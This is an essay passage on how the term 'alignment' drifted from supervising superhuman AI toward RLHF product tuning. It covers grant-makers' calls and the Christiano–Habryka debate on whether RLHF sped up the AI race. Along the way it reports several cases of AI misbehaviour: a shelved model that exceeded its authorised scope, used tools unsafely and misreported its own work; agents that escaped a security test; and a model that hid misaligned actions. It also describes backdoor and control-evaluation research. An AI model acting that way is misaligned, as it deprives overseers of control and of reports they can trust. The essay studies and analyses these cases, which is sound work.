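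In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes how OpenAI would review the documents. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert.

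Much of this would have been familiar to the early alignment researchers. Amodei and colleagues had written about reward hacking in 2016, and a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test is a mild form of the treacherous turn Christiano feared. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, before the model has any customers, so their purpose can't just be to make a product more agreeable. OpenAI also had an ordinary interest in keeping its models from breaking into other companies' computers. But to prevent that, it now had to ask the original alignment question of whether a highly capable system would work around the people in charge of it.

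### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The published explanation comes mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done.

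Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the problem with scope. The model would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles without also pushing past its limits.

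MIRI illustrated this problem in its 2016 agenda with the search for a Parkinson's cure, and the case also fits the agenda's argument that better systems may be harder to supervise. Ren and colleagues had found that alignment scores generally rose with capability, but here a more capable model did worse on alignment tests, and the company held it back. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but the tests were evidently measuring something other than capability.

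The tests mostly check intent alignment, as far as behaviour can reveal it, by comparing what a model did with what the user had authorised, and what it reported with what it did. They don't check whether the model's goals are good for anyone besides the user, so they don't test value alignment in Russell's sense. The decision to shelve the release was also about product quality as well as danger, since a customer would have good reason to reject an agent that misreports its own work. Jain said that OpenAI's standard is particularly high for models it releases to users. The shelved release is therefore weaker evidence of the older meaning's return than the suspended training runs, because no customer was waiting to use the model in those cases.

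### Can developers tell whether a model is aligned?

Krueger argues that companies still claim too much when they call a model aligned. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he writes that they mean "it seems that way to them". He thinks that finding out whether alignment has succeeded, which he calls the assurance problem, may be much harder than alignment itself. He compares training a model to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. The owner can see that the dog performs, but has to guess what it wants. Krueger believes developers are unable to give strong justification for calling their models aligned, and says they are also unwilling to.

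By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had conceded much of this. In September its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that the company therefore relies heavily on containment during training. OpenAI was asking for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior", a more modest phrase than "an aligned model". Krueger's charge of unwillingness now looks somewhat unfair to OpenAI, but his doubt about ability stands, because the long-running model had passed the tests that existed before OpenAI's staff began using it.

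Krueger also objects to talk of "solving" alignment, because models have never been perfectly aligned and nobody knows how aligned is enough. Jain's "bar" is OpenAI's own answer to that question for one product. Krueger expects developers to move from tools that wait for the next instruction to agents that guess what their users would want and do it unasked. Such an agent would have no clearly authorised task to stay within, so the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would reveal less about it. People would have to trust the agent's values, and Krueger fears that if its values differed even slightly from theirs, people might be unable to take back control.

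Even so, many researchers may not connect alignment with any of this. Krueger recalls one who recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "alignment" as the term more specific to existential safety, and he thinks the same researcher might have said the opposite at that time. One conversation can't show how common the attitude is, and Krueger has a stake in the argument. But someone who learned the word from papers on preference fine-tuning could easily say the same, even in the year when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models because it wasn't sure they were aligned.

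## What the early funders said they were paying for, 2015–2026

Early funders of alignment research had to define the term so that applicants knew what to propose. In August 2017 Paul Christiano, who was working on RLHF at OpenAI, offered about $120,000 for independent research, at $10,000 per month of full-time work. His announcement, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017), defined AI alignment as building systems "which robustly advance human interests". This is broader than the intent alignment he defined eight months later, which requires only that a system try to do what its operator wants, even if it harms other people.

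He set narrower conditions for the money. The work had to make "differential progress", meaning that it advanced alignment more than AI in general, and it had to address existential risk from AI's irreversible, unintended effects on society rather than short-term problems. Both sides of the later argument about what "alignment" originally meant could quote this document. Christiano's definition doesn't mention extinction, which fits his claim that alignment never meant only that, but the reason for the funding was existential risk, which fits his critic's claim about what people had in mind.

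Christiano expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or researchers with unusual backgrounds. One of his 20 suggested topics was designing an aligned AI using a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can compute things no real computer could. Others were closer to what the field later took up. He asked how few human judgements a system could learn from, and how an AI could give an overseer the information needed to evaluate it. Under "scalable transparency", he asked for ways to understand a model's internal behaviour that would prevent a treacherous turn and keep working in very powerful models. The list includes iterated amplification but not its close relative, AI safety via debate, which was first proposed the following year.

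Christiano also offered to put a price on results after the work was done. In his example, a researcher receives $60,000 for six months, and he later values her work at $300,000. She sells him 30 per cent of the credit for $90,000, which pays for her next project. This would have given an unusually clear record of what a funder thought he had bought, but the scheme was optional, and Christiano later stopped making grants.

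### Paying for a field

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, issued the first formal call for proposals on AI safety in January 2015, with money from Elon Musk. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI planned to give about $6 million to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. It gave priority to research that would still help if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, including work on near-term problems that might be a first step toward that goal. It expected to spend only about half the money on computer science. For example, a philosopher studying how a driverless car should weigh a small risk of injury against certain damage to property could also apply.

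FLI wanted to support research that would otherwise not happen, and warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from government science agencies or corporate research. An idea that succeeds commercially no longer meets that condition. Preference fine-tuning stopped needing such a donor once companies found that it pleased their customers.

That July, FLI selected 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 of this. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two reasons for the contribution: the output of the extra projects and the "less tangible benefits" of supporting the first such call. Open Philanthropy thought it was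 too early to know which research would matter, so it wanted experts from different backgrounds to try different approaches.

It did favour some topics, including transparency. It thought people might increasingly need to check the reasoning behind an AI system's decisions, and that capabilities researchers might not prioritise this. One of the winning projects, led by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Others, led by Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans, studied how a machine could learn what people value.

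The following year Open Philanthropy gave Russell's university $5,555,550 over five years to start a research centre, in a grant dated 29 August (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The centre's possible topics included learning human values from text and video, and handling goals that contain poorly defined terms such as "health". But Open Philanthropy justified the grant mostly by its expected benefits to the field. It argued that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and that a well-funded one at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning.

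Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast for the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers. The centre could meet both conditions without solving any research problems. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for five more years so that the centre could expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts the renewal at $11,955,246, a figure updated in 2024.

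Open Philanthropy was much less drawn to MIRI's technical programme. It gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. In October 2017 it awarded another $3,750,000 over three years. Smaller projects had other funders. By 2020 the donor-backed Long-Term Future Fund was increasingly giving to individuals, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

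### Paying for influence

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant for a different purpose, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Farquhar (2017) estimated in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that AI safety funding from all sources was about $6.6 million in 2016. The grant alone would give OpenAI $10 million a year, though most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI in general.

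OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this role. It thought working closely with OpenAI was much more likely to have the kind of impact it wanted than "supporting any particular line of research". It also hoped involvement with a leading laboratory would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work to reduce AI risk and improve the careers open to people who wanted to do it.

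Karnofsky planned to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". One question for later reviews was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. Outsiders can't easily answer that, because OpenAI's leaders already seemed to share Open Philanthropy's concern about advanced AI and could have done their later safety work without a new board member.

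The funders and the researchers were also often the same people. Christiano and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Christiano had also won money through FLI's grant call, which Amodei helped to judge. In 2017, Christiano offered grants of his own. These funders wrote about alignment in the vocabulary of a small circle, so their documents are weak evidence of what anyone outside it understood by the word.

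### How a funder judged its own grant

About 18 months after the FLI projects began, Open Philanthropy published a review of its grant, which it found hard to assess because the main purpose had been to develop the field. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but these totals don't measure progress on controlling advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to benefit the field, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It attributed about eight projects more directly to its own funding, because they had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Its staff had little confidence in some of these judgements because they had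 not examined the projects in depth.

The review also counted two possible benefits outside the projects. Russell had persuaded the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, to include language similar to FLI's in a call of its own. Open Philanthropy thought the call might also be connected to a new programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" at DARPA, the American military research agency, though it had no specific evidence. A military programme on explaining AI decisions was welcome to a funder trying to build a field, even if the programme's managers never thought about machines more capable than people.

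Open Philanthropy had nevertheless become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Its review names no examples, to protect the projects' reputations, so it isn't clear whether this had happened often or was mainly a risk that reviewers had noticed. About seven years later, the Center for AI Safety's 2024 study made a similar complaint about benchmarks.

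The review was quite candid, but not independent. It reports the opinions of two staff members. Howie Lempel believed the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure they had been worth his time. The other, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI run the call before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

### What donors funded and what the field adopted

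The donors wanted to solve a technical problem, build a research field, and gain influence or legitimacy. A method can spread widely and still achieve only one of these aims.

| | What donors offered to fund | What mainstream machine learning adopted | Which aim this meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Research on learning human values, MIRI's agenda, general support for OpenAI | Preference fine-tuning, often under the name "alignment" | A larger field and a respectable name; the technical problem is still open |
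| Interpretability | Systems that explain their decisions, and transparency that could prevent a treacherous turn | Methods for studying a model's internals, many of them older than the label "mechanistic" | A larger field, and some progress on the technical problem |
| Debate | Its relatives, amplification and informed oversight | Multi-agent debate and language-model judges, which mostly had other origins | None clearly; researchers are still testing safety debate |

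The field did grow, judging by Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at leading conferences, although their count included a broad range of topics. Legitimacy is harder to assess, because the field's name can become respectable without the concern behind it. Krueger's acquaintance who worked on alignment but not safety belonged to a respectable profession, but Open Philanthropy had wanted respect for work on AI risk.

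The clearest progress on the technical problem is in interpretability, where Anthropic's auditors found a planted goal, though such a goal is a much easier target than the treacherous turn Christiano wanted to prevent. RLHF learns from human judgements, which is roughly what the value-learning projects wanted a machine to do, but it does not show how to supervise a system more capable than the people judging it.

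Companies paid for most of the decisive work. Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF in 2017 at OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind. OpenAI still depended partly on donors then, so the first experiments can't be credited solely to company or donor money. InstructGPT was clearly company-funded. OpenAI published it in 2022, about two years after the three-year grant should have ended, and trained it largely on prompts its customers had written. Anthropic, another company, defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

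Olah's team introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its spread to reports that team members wrote after moving to Anthropic. Donors had more influence at universities, where grants were one reason the "mechanistic" label appealed to researchers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method at OpenAI while it had a grant from Open Philanthropy, but the grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work.

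The money therefore mattered least for RLHF, the method that spread furthest. FLI and Christiano had both expected this kind of division, since they wanted to fund research that companies and ordinary laboratories would neglect. RLHF also may not meet Christiano's condition of differential progress, which requires research to advance alignment more than it advances AI in general. RLHF made language models much more useful to customers, so whether it meets the condition depends on how much it contributed to solving the harder problem.

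### What counts as alignment research now

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million for research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes misaligned systems as ones that might "pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people. It still includes superintelligence, the original rationale, among its reasons for funding the work. RLHF, which in 2017 was a new method that safety researchers hoped to build on, appears in the 2025 call as an existing defence that a sufficiently capable system could subvert by deceiving its human overseers.

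Much of the call is therefore about attacking current methods. In one kind of project, researchers train a model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, then test whether standard safety training removes the behaviour. Another kind, called a control evaluation, could apply to debates about whether a program is safe to run. One team would control the debaters and try to get a harmful program past the judge, while another team would try to stop them. Irving and his colleagues had relied on competition to keep debaters honest, whereas a control evaluation assumes that some or all of the models may be working against the people who set up the debate.

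In its guidance on finding inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy (2025) accepts only "competent" violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a goal it shouldn't have. An agent that finds someone else's passwords and uses them to finish a task would count, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong would not. Open Philanthropy expects mistakes like the wrong date to disappear as models become more capable. This restriction is a practical version of Christiano's differential progress, since it excludes problems that ordinary progress will probably solve.

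The 2025 call is much closer to mainstream machine learning than Christiano's list was. Most of its areas involve experiments on language models, and applicants face a "high bar" if they want to clarify the risks conceptually or propose an entirely new way to align superintelligence. A proposal to work on Christiano's hypercomputer question would have had trouble meeting that bar. This emphasis is slightly odd, because Open Philanthropy also doubts that any existing technique will work on superhuman systems and thinks fundamental research is needed. It admits that its list leans towards areas its evaluators know. Christiano gave applicants a similar warning in 2017, though he knew different areas.

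Interpretability has also become more practical. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund everything from "useful kludges" to new ways of breaking down a model's computation. It was most eager to fund realistic applications, because researchers had found few cases where interpretability worked better than methods that ignore a model's internals. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for changing direction later that year.

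Governments now fund this work too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first round grew to over £27 million for more than 60 projects (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). The project's backers include charities, the Canadian and Australian governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so companies that sell aligned chatbots are helping to pay for alignment research in the older sense.

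The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two questions. The first is how to design AI systems that don't attempt actions that threaten "our collective security", which is close to intent alignment but limited to dangerous acts. The second is how to prevent such actions even when a system attempts them, which brings containment into alignment research. Bostrom would have called both questions the control problem, but Christiano had deliberately left containment out of his definition of alignment.

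Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, prefers the word "trustworthy". Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy, and the programme offers grants of up to $5 million. The programme's aims are more specific than its name. They include forecasting misalignment and overseeing systems with "superhuman capabilities", according to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*. A separate call on interpretability, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), seeks ways to detect and reduce deception, such as a model knowingly giving users misleading advice. It accepts any relevant technical method and does not require reverse engineering.

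These funders would respond differently to a proposal to study the chatbot that praised a restaurant plan with an unaffordable rent. Christiano's 2017 funding was not for short-term problems, so the applicant would have had to explain how the work would help with much stronger systems. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covers AI systems that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores, and the chatbot's flattery could be a small example. AISI would probably reject the project because bad advice about a restaurant doesn't threaten collective security. Schmidt Sciences might fund it under the interpretability call if the applicant had a way to tell whether the chatbot had detected the problem with the rent.

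## Does diluted adoption count as success?

By the mid-2020s, far more people were working on something called alignment than the early donors could have paid for, and many of them never thought about machines that surpass their overseers. Some researchers who share the donors' worry about such machines are pleased with this result, and others think it did harm. Some critics doubt that the original worry deserved so much attention.

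### Building the simple version first

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends early work on RLHF by arguing that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solutions. Suppose a researcher in 2016 wanted to study AI systems that deceive the people who rate them. Hardly anyone was training capable systems on human ratings, so the researcher could only predict a failure that no one had seen. Sceptics could reply that there were plenty of ordinary failures to fix first. Once RLHF worked, the researcher could train a system, give it raters who were easy to fool, and measure how often it fooled them.

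Christiano also thought that much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and was necessary only if human judgements were too expensive to train on. He valued the engineering experience that RLHF provided, too. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice, but Christiano thought some of them were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He feared that if the community avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, it would have little practical skill when it needed to build something harder.

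Researchers went on to study RLHF's failures. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) had 32 authors from MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. They would have had much less reason to write it if developers had not adopted RLHF.

The forum member who expected people to water down any mainstream term for catastrophe thought the term would otherwise not become mainstream at all. If that is right, diluted adoption should be judged against the realistic alternative, a small field that most AI researchers ignored, rather than against faithful adoption.

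Critics reply that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, because they would be embarrassed by a chatbot that insulted customers. One participant in an earlier discussion suggested leaving RLHF to the companies, so that the few safety researchers could study the problems it wouldn't solve. The contributor who had expected debate to work with models the size of Curie was more troubled by the timing. Most methods meant to follow RLHF worked poorly until models were much larger, so researchers could have spent those years on methods suited to small models and waited for someone else to build RLHF.

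This weakens the case for starting as early as 2017, but it does less to weaken the claim that the harder methods need the simple one. The safety method called debate, for example, trains its players on a judge's verdicts, so someone had to learn how to train on verdicts first.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January an estimated 100 million people a month were using it. Christiano published his defence that month, writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

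Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said this confused him. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on well-written dialogues. OpenAI had released one model trained by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy to access, and surprised people who had not noticed how good language models had become. He believed they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

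The dispute over the $10 billion was partly about what counts as investment in AI. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Another participant thought this was too high. If each employee required $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people at one company, and the largest technology companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. But once Christiano understood how broad Habryka's total was, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 per cent.

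They then estimated how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive. Christiano guessed that OpenAI could have delayed it by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI and so do three to five times as much harm per dollar as other AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share about four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought dangerous AI perhaps a few days closer.

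Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for its aggressive replies, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

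One critic thought Christiano's argument defeated itself. If companies would have built RLHF anyway, his team's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, his team was responsible for the harm. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen sooner or in a different way. This is a fair answer, but it means that RLHF's early arrival produced both harm and benefit, and any judgment of the work has to weigh the two.

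Christiano also doubted that slower progress in those years would have made AI much safer. He argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first and then rush to catch up. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he cared more about approaching that point gradually than about delaying the start. His argument assumes that people won't decide together not to rush, though a commenter replied that they could.

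All these figures are guesses made during an argument, and Habryka's main worry is hard to express in weeks. He feared that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors, that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs, and that regulation would become harder once both were fully committed. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals. Neither had much evidence. The number of careless competitors may matter more than a delay of one month or four.

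### Harms that people already suffer

In December 2022 Christiano warned that if companies used alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious, frustrated users might come to associate the whole problem of alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". He wanted to keep alignment distinct from its near-term applications.

Casper, the lead author of the RLHF survey, agreed with the warning but thought safety researchers should put much more emphasis on present uses of AI. His first reason was that harms such as discrimination and unemployment matter in themselves, even if they could never lead to extinction. His other reasons concerned existential safety. To make self-driving cars reliable, people would have to learn how to detect unfamiliar situations, and to fix recommender systems, they would have to learn to distinguish what users want from what they seem to want. Laws against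 discriminatory AI could create an inspection system that would later stop more dangerous products. Researchers who worked on these problems could also become allies, and Casper thought that dismissing them caused far more hostility to alignment than inoffensive chatbots did.

Christiano accepted much of this but did not want people to misunderstand his own research. He was working on ways to detect when a model produces a normal-looking answer through an abnormal internal process. Anyone who thought the aim was to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices strange, and would be right to ask why he wasn't studying how cars fail. He would regard support based on that misunderstanding as "kind of dishonest".

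Casper replied that a tool good enough to find a deceptive goal should also find ordinary faults, since in both cases some input makes the system behave badly. Another participant persuasively countered that a tool for checking whether a model honestly reports what it knows would be little use in a self-driving car, which crashes because it can't drive safely rather than because it chooses not to. Lessons about reliability probably transfer to stronger systems, but learning about hidden motives may require systems that can hide them.

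In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai is also concerned with present harms, but she gives the mainstream sense of alignment little credit for dealing with them. She calls much alignment work "product development in disguise". Companies have long asked focus groups which version of a product they prefer, and she describes this as the original reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI companies' criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may be reasonable for a chatbot, but they are also good selling points.

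Dai argues that such training teaches a chatbot to sound good without making it good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both called her Mei and described her as shy, studious and diligent. Training had taught ChatGPT to avoid racial slurs, but a model can do that and still reproduce the stereotype. This was only one informal test, though its result fits what Ouyang and colleagues found about bias in InstructGPT.

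She is equally critical of the people who warn about extinction. She argues that an AI system can only cause a catastrophe if people first trust it with important decisions and give it access to money, computers or power grids. Talk of immensely capable AI makes people more likely to do this because it advertises the product. She would therefore look to people who already study algorithms in courts and hospitals, where a program might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities.

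The events of July 2026 count partly against her argument, because nobody decided to let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. But people at OpenAI did decide to run very capable agents in a cybersecurity test they could escape from, which is the kind of institutional choice she wants people to study.

Whether the mainstream sense of alignment is an improvement depends on what its users do with it. Reducing discrimination in hiring software is valuable work that the early alignment agendas mostly ignored, but making a chatbot more pleasant for paying customers may help neither the people already harmed by AI nor anyone threatened by it later. One reader of Casper's reply suggested concentrating on widely used products whose makers have little commercial reason to fix them, such as recommender systems.

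### Success at what?

Perhaps the question has no answer, because nobody can say how much a word's meaning has changed if it was never fixed. Early definitions of alignment disagreed, and later researchers added more. Kirk and colleagues found writers who wanted to align AI with people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations or goals. Some wanted to align it with preferences, which could be the ones people state, the ones their behaviour reveals, or the ones they would have under ideal conditions.

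Stated and revealed preferences can conflict even in trivial cases. Suppose someone says they want to exercise more but spends every evening watching videos. A system aligned with their stated preferences would suggest a run, while one aligned with their revealed preferences would suggest another video. If both systems count as aligned, it is hard to say which developer has diluted the idea.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims that the word has a single rightful owner. But the early writers shared a concern about how to supervise systems more capable than people, and that concern can serve as a standard for success whatever "alignment" means. Someone who thinks it was the wrong priority will want a different standard, but that is a disagreement about which dangers matter, which defining the word wouldn't settle.

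### What the evidence can settle

People who accept that standard can still disagree about whether work on the original problem grew, whether the adopted methods help solve it, whether adoption brought the danger closer, and whether the shared name misleads people in charge.

AI safety research almost certainly grew. One group had a language model classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences and counted 9 AI safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences had taken place. Five of the 2019 papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, as did 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the group could retrieve. The number of linked papers therefore rose thirtyfold while their share fell from more than half to about 16 per cent, roughly as one would expect if an idea spread and became diluted at the same time.

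A paper linked to a safety organisation doesn't necessarily concern systems stronger than their overseers. The group considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk but found that language models did this poorly. Some of the growth also came from researchers who used to post on forums and now submit to conferences. However, the number of full-time technical staff at AI safety organisations also grew, from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, according to a separate estimate. That estimate may be too low, since a researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley said the centre had about 18 such staff, not the 10 listed.

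It is less clear whether the adopted methods help. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers. Before training it, Anthropic found and fixed many tasks that would have rewarded cheating, but missed others. In earlier experiments, Anthropic had deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its ordinary training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This result is mildly encouraging, but the experiments used much weaker models, which Anthropic says significantly limits its confidence in the result.

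Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model tried to hide what they were doing. So the training seems to have made current models much better behaved without removing the kind of behaviour that worried the early researchers. Anthropic thought its mistakes in training and monitoring were tolerable for this model, but said the same standard would not be good enough for more capable ones.

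Anthropic called Mythos Preview the "best-aligned model that we have released to date", yet put its overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both statements can be true because Anthropic considers separately how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose an older model attempts a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, which makes one harmful success per 100,000 tasks. A new model that makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 5 per cent of them would be better aligned but more dangerous, with 2.5 harmful successes per 100,000 tasks.

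A minister or company director who heard only the first statement might easily conclude that the new model was safer. Anthropic put the two findings close together, which is good practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, uses a separate term, "mundane alignment", for the model's everyday good behaviour. Neither example shows how often the word "alignment" misleads people, and no survey of officials or executives seems to have tested this. At OpenAI, at least, the label did not reassure managers in 2026, when they stopped training models that had already been through a great deal of alignment work.

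Critics fear that RLHF hides visible misbehaviour that might have warned people. One argued that it lets any company train away the symptoms of misalignment and leave the cause in place. Christiano conceded that some outputs look fine but are bad, but answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers whose judgements stronger overseers then check. He also thought that without RLHF, companies would have used cruder patches rather than looking for a deeper solution. This is probably true of companies in a hurry, but it is less reassuring for customers, who see only the patched model.

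There is some evidence of the backlash Christiano feared. Reboot, the magazine that first published Dai's essay, later ran a piece called "AI Alignment Is Censorship". Krueger similarly describes politicians conflating AI safety with "wokeness". These examples don't show whether dilution caused the hostility or whether people who dislike restrictions on AI would have objected anyway.

### An illustrative sum

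A hypothetical example helps show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that without mainstream adoption there would be 100 alignment researchers, all working on the original problem. With adoption there are 5,000, and 4 per cent of them, or 200, work on the original problem. That is twice as many as without adoption, even though 96 per cent of the field works on something else.

A slightly fuller comparison counts the work done before dangerous systems arrive:

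W = N × [s + (1 − s)u] × (T − d).

N is the number of researchers, and s is the share who work directly on the original problem. u is how useful each of the others is compared with a direct researcher. If u is 0.02, fifty of them contribute as much as one direct researcher, and if u is negative, they do harm. T is the number of years until dangerous systems would arrive without adoption, here 10, and d is how many years sooner they arrive because of it. Without adoption, the small field of 100 researchers produces 100 × 10 = 1,000 researcher-years, so adoption is a success if W, the equivalent total with adoption, is more than 1,000.

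| Share on the original problem | Usefulness of each other researcher | Time lost | Researcher-years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | None | 2,000 | Success |
| 1% | 0 | None | 500 | Failure |
| 1% | 0.02 | None | 1,490 | Success |
| 4% | −0.03 | None | 560 | Failure |
| 4% | 0 | 16 weeks | 1,938 | Success |
| 4% | 0 | 6 years | 800 | Failure |

If the other researchers contribute nothing, adoption counts as a failure when the share falls below 2 per cent. Their usefulness matters even more than the share, because there are so many of them. At a share of 4 per cent, adoption becomes a failure if each of the other 4,800 does harm equal to a little over 2 per cent of the good a direct researcher does. At a share of 1 per cent, it becomes a success if each of the others does slightly more than 1 per cent as much good as a direct researcher. Nobody can measure the usefulness of research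 that precisely, so two well-informed people could easily reach opposite verdicts.

Lost time makes little difference, since even Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks removes only about 3 per cent of the work. Adoption would have to bring the danger five years closer to cancel the gain. But the formula counts only the research time lost to acceleration, not the extra competitors that worried him most. If the added competition made developers half as likely to use the researchers' discoveries, the 2,000 researcher-years would be worth only 1,000, and the whole advantage would disappear.

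The comparison also assumes that the small field would have stayed small. According to the estimate of staff at safety organisations, their technical workforce had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate, 100 researchers would become 214 in four years, more than the 200 in the diluted field. But industry was adopting the ideas during that growth, so the rate can't show how fast the field would have grown without that adoption.

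Someone who shares Casper's concern for present harms would value the other 4,800 researchers differently. If half of them reduced harms that mattered as much as the original problem, u would be 0.5 and the total would be 26,000 researcher-years. On that view, adoption is so clearly a success that the remaining assumptions hardly matter, unless the race greatly increases the chance of a catastrophe.

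### Alignment, interpretability and debate

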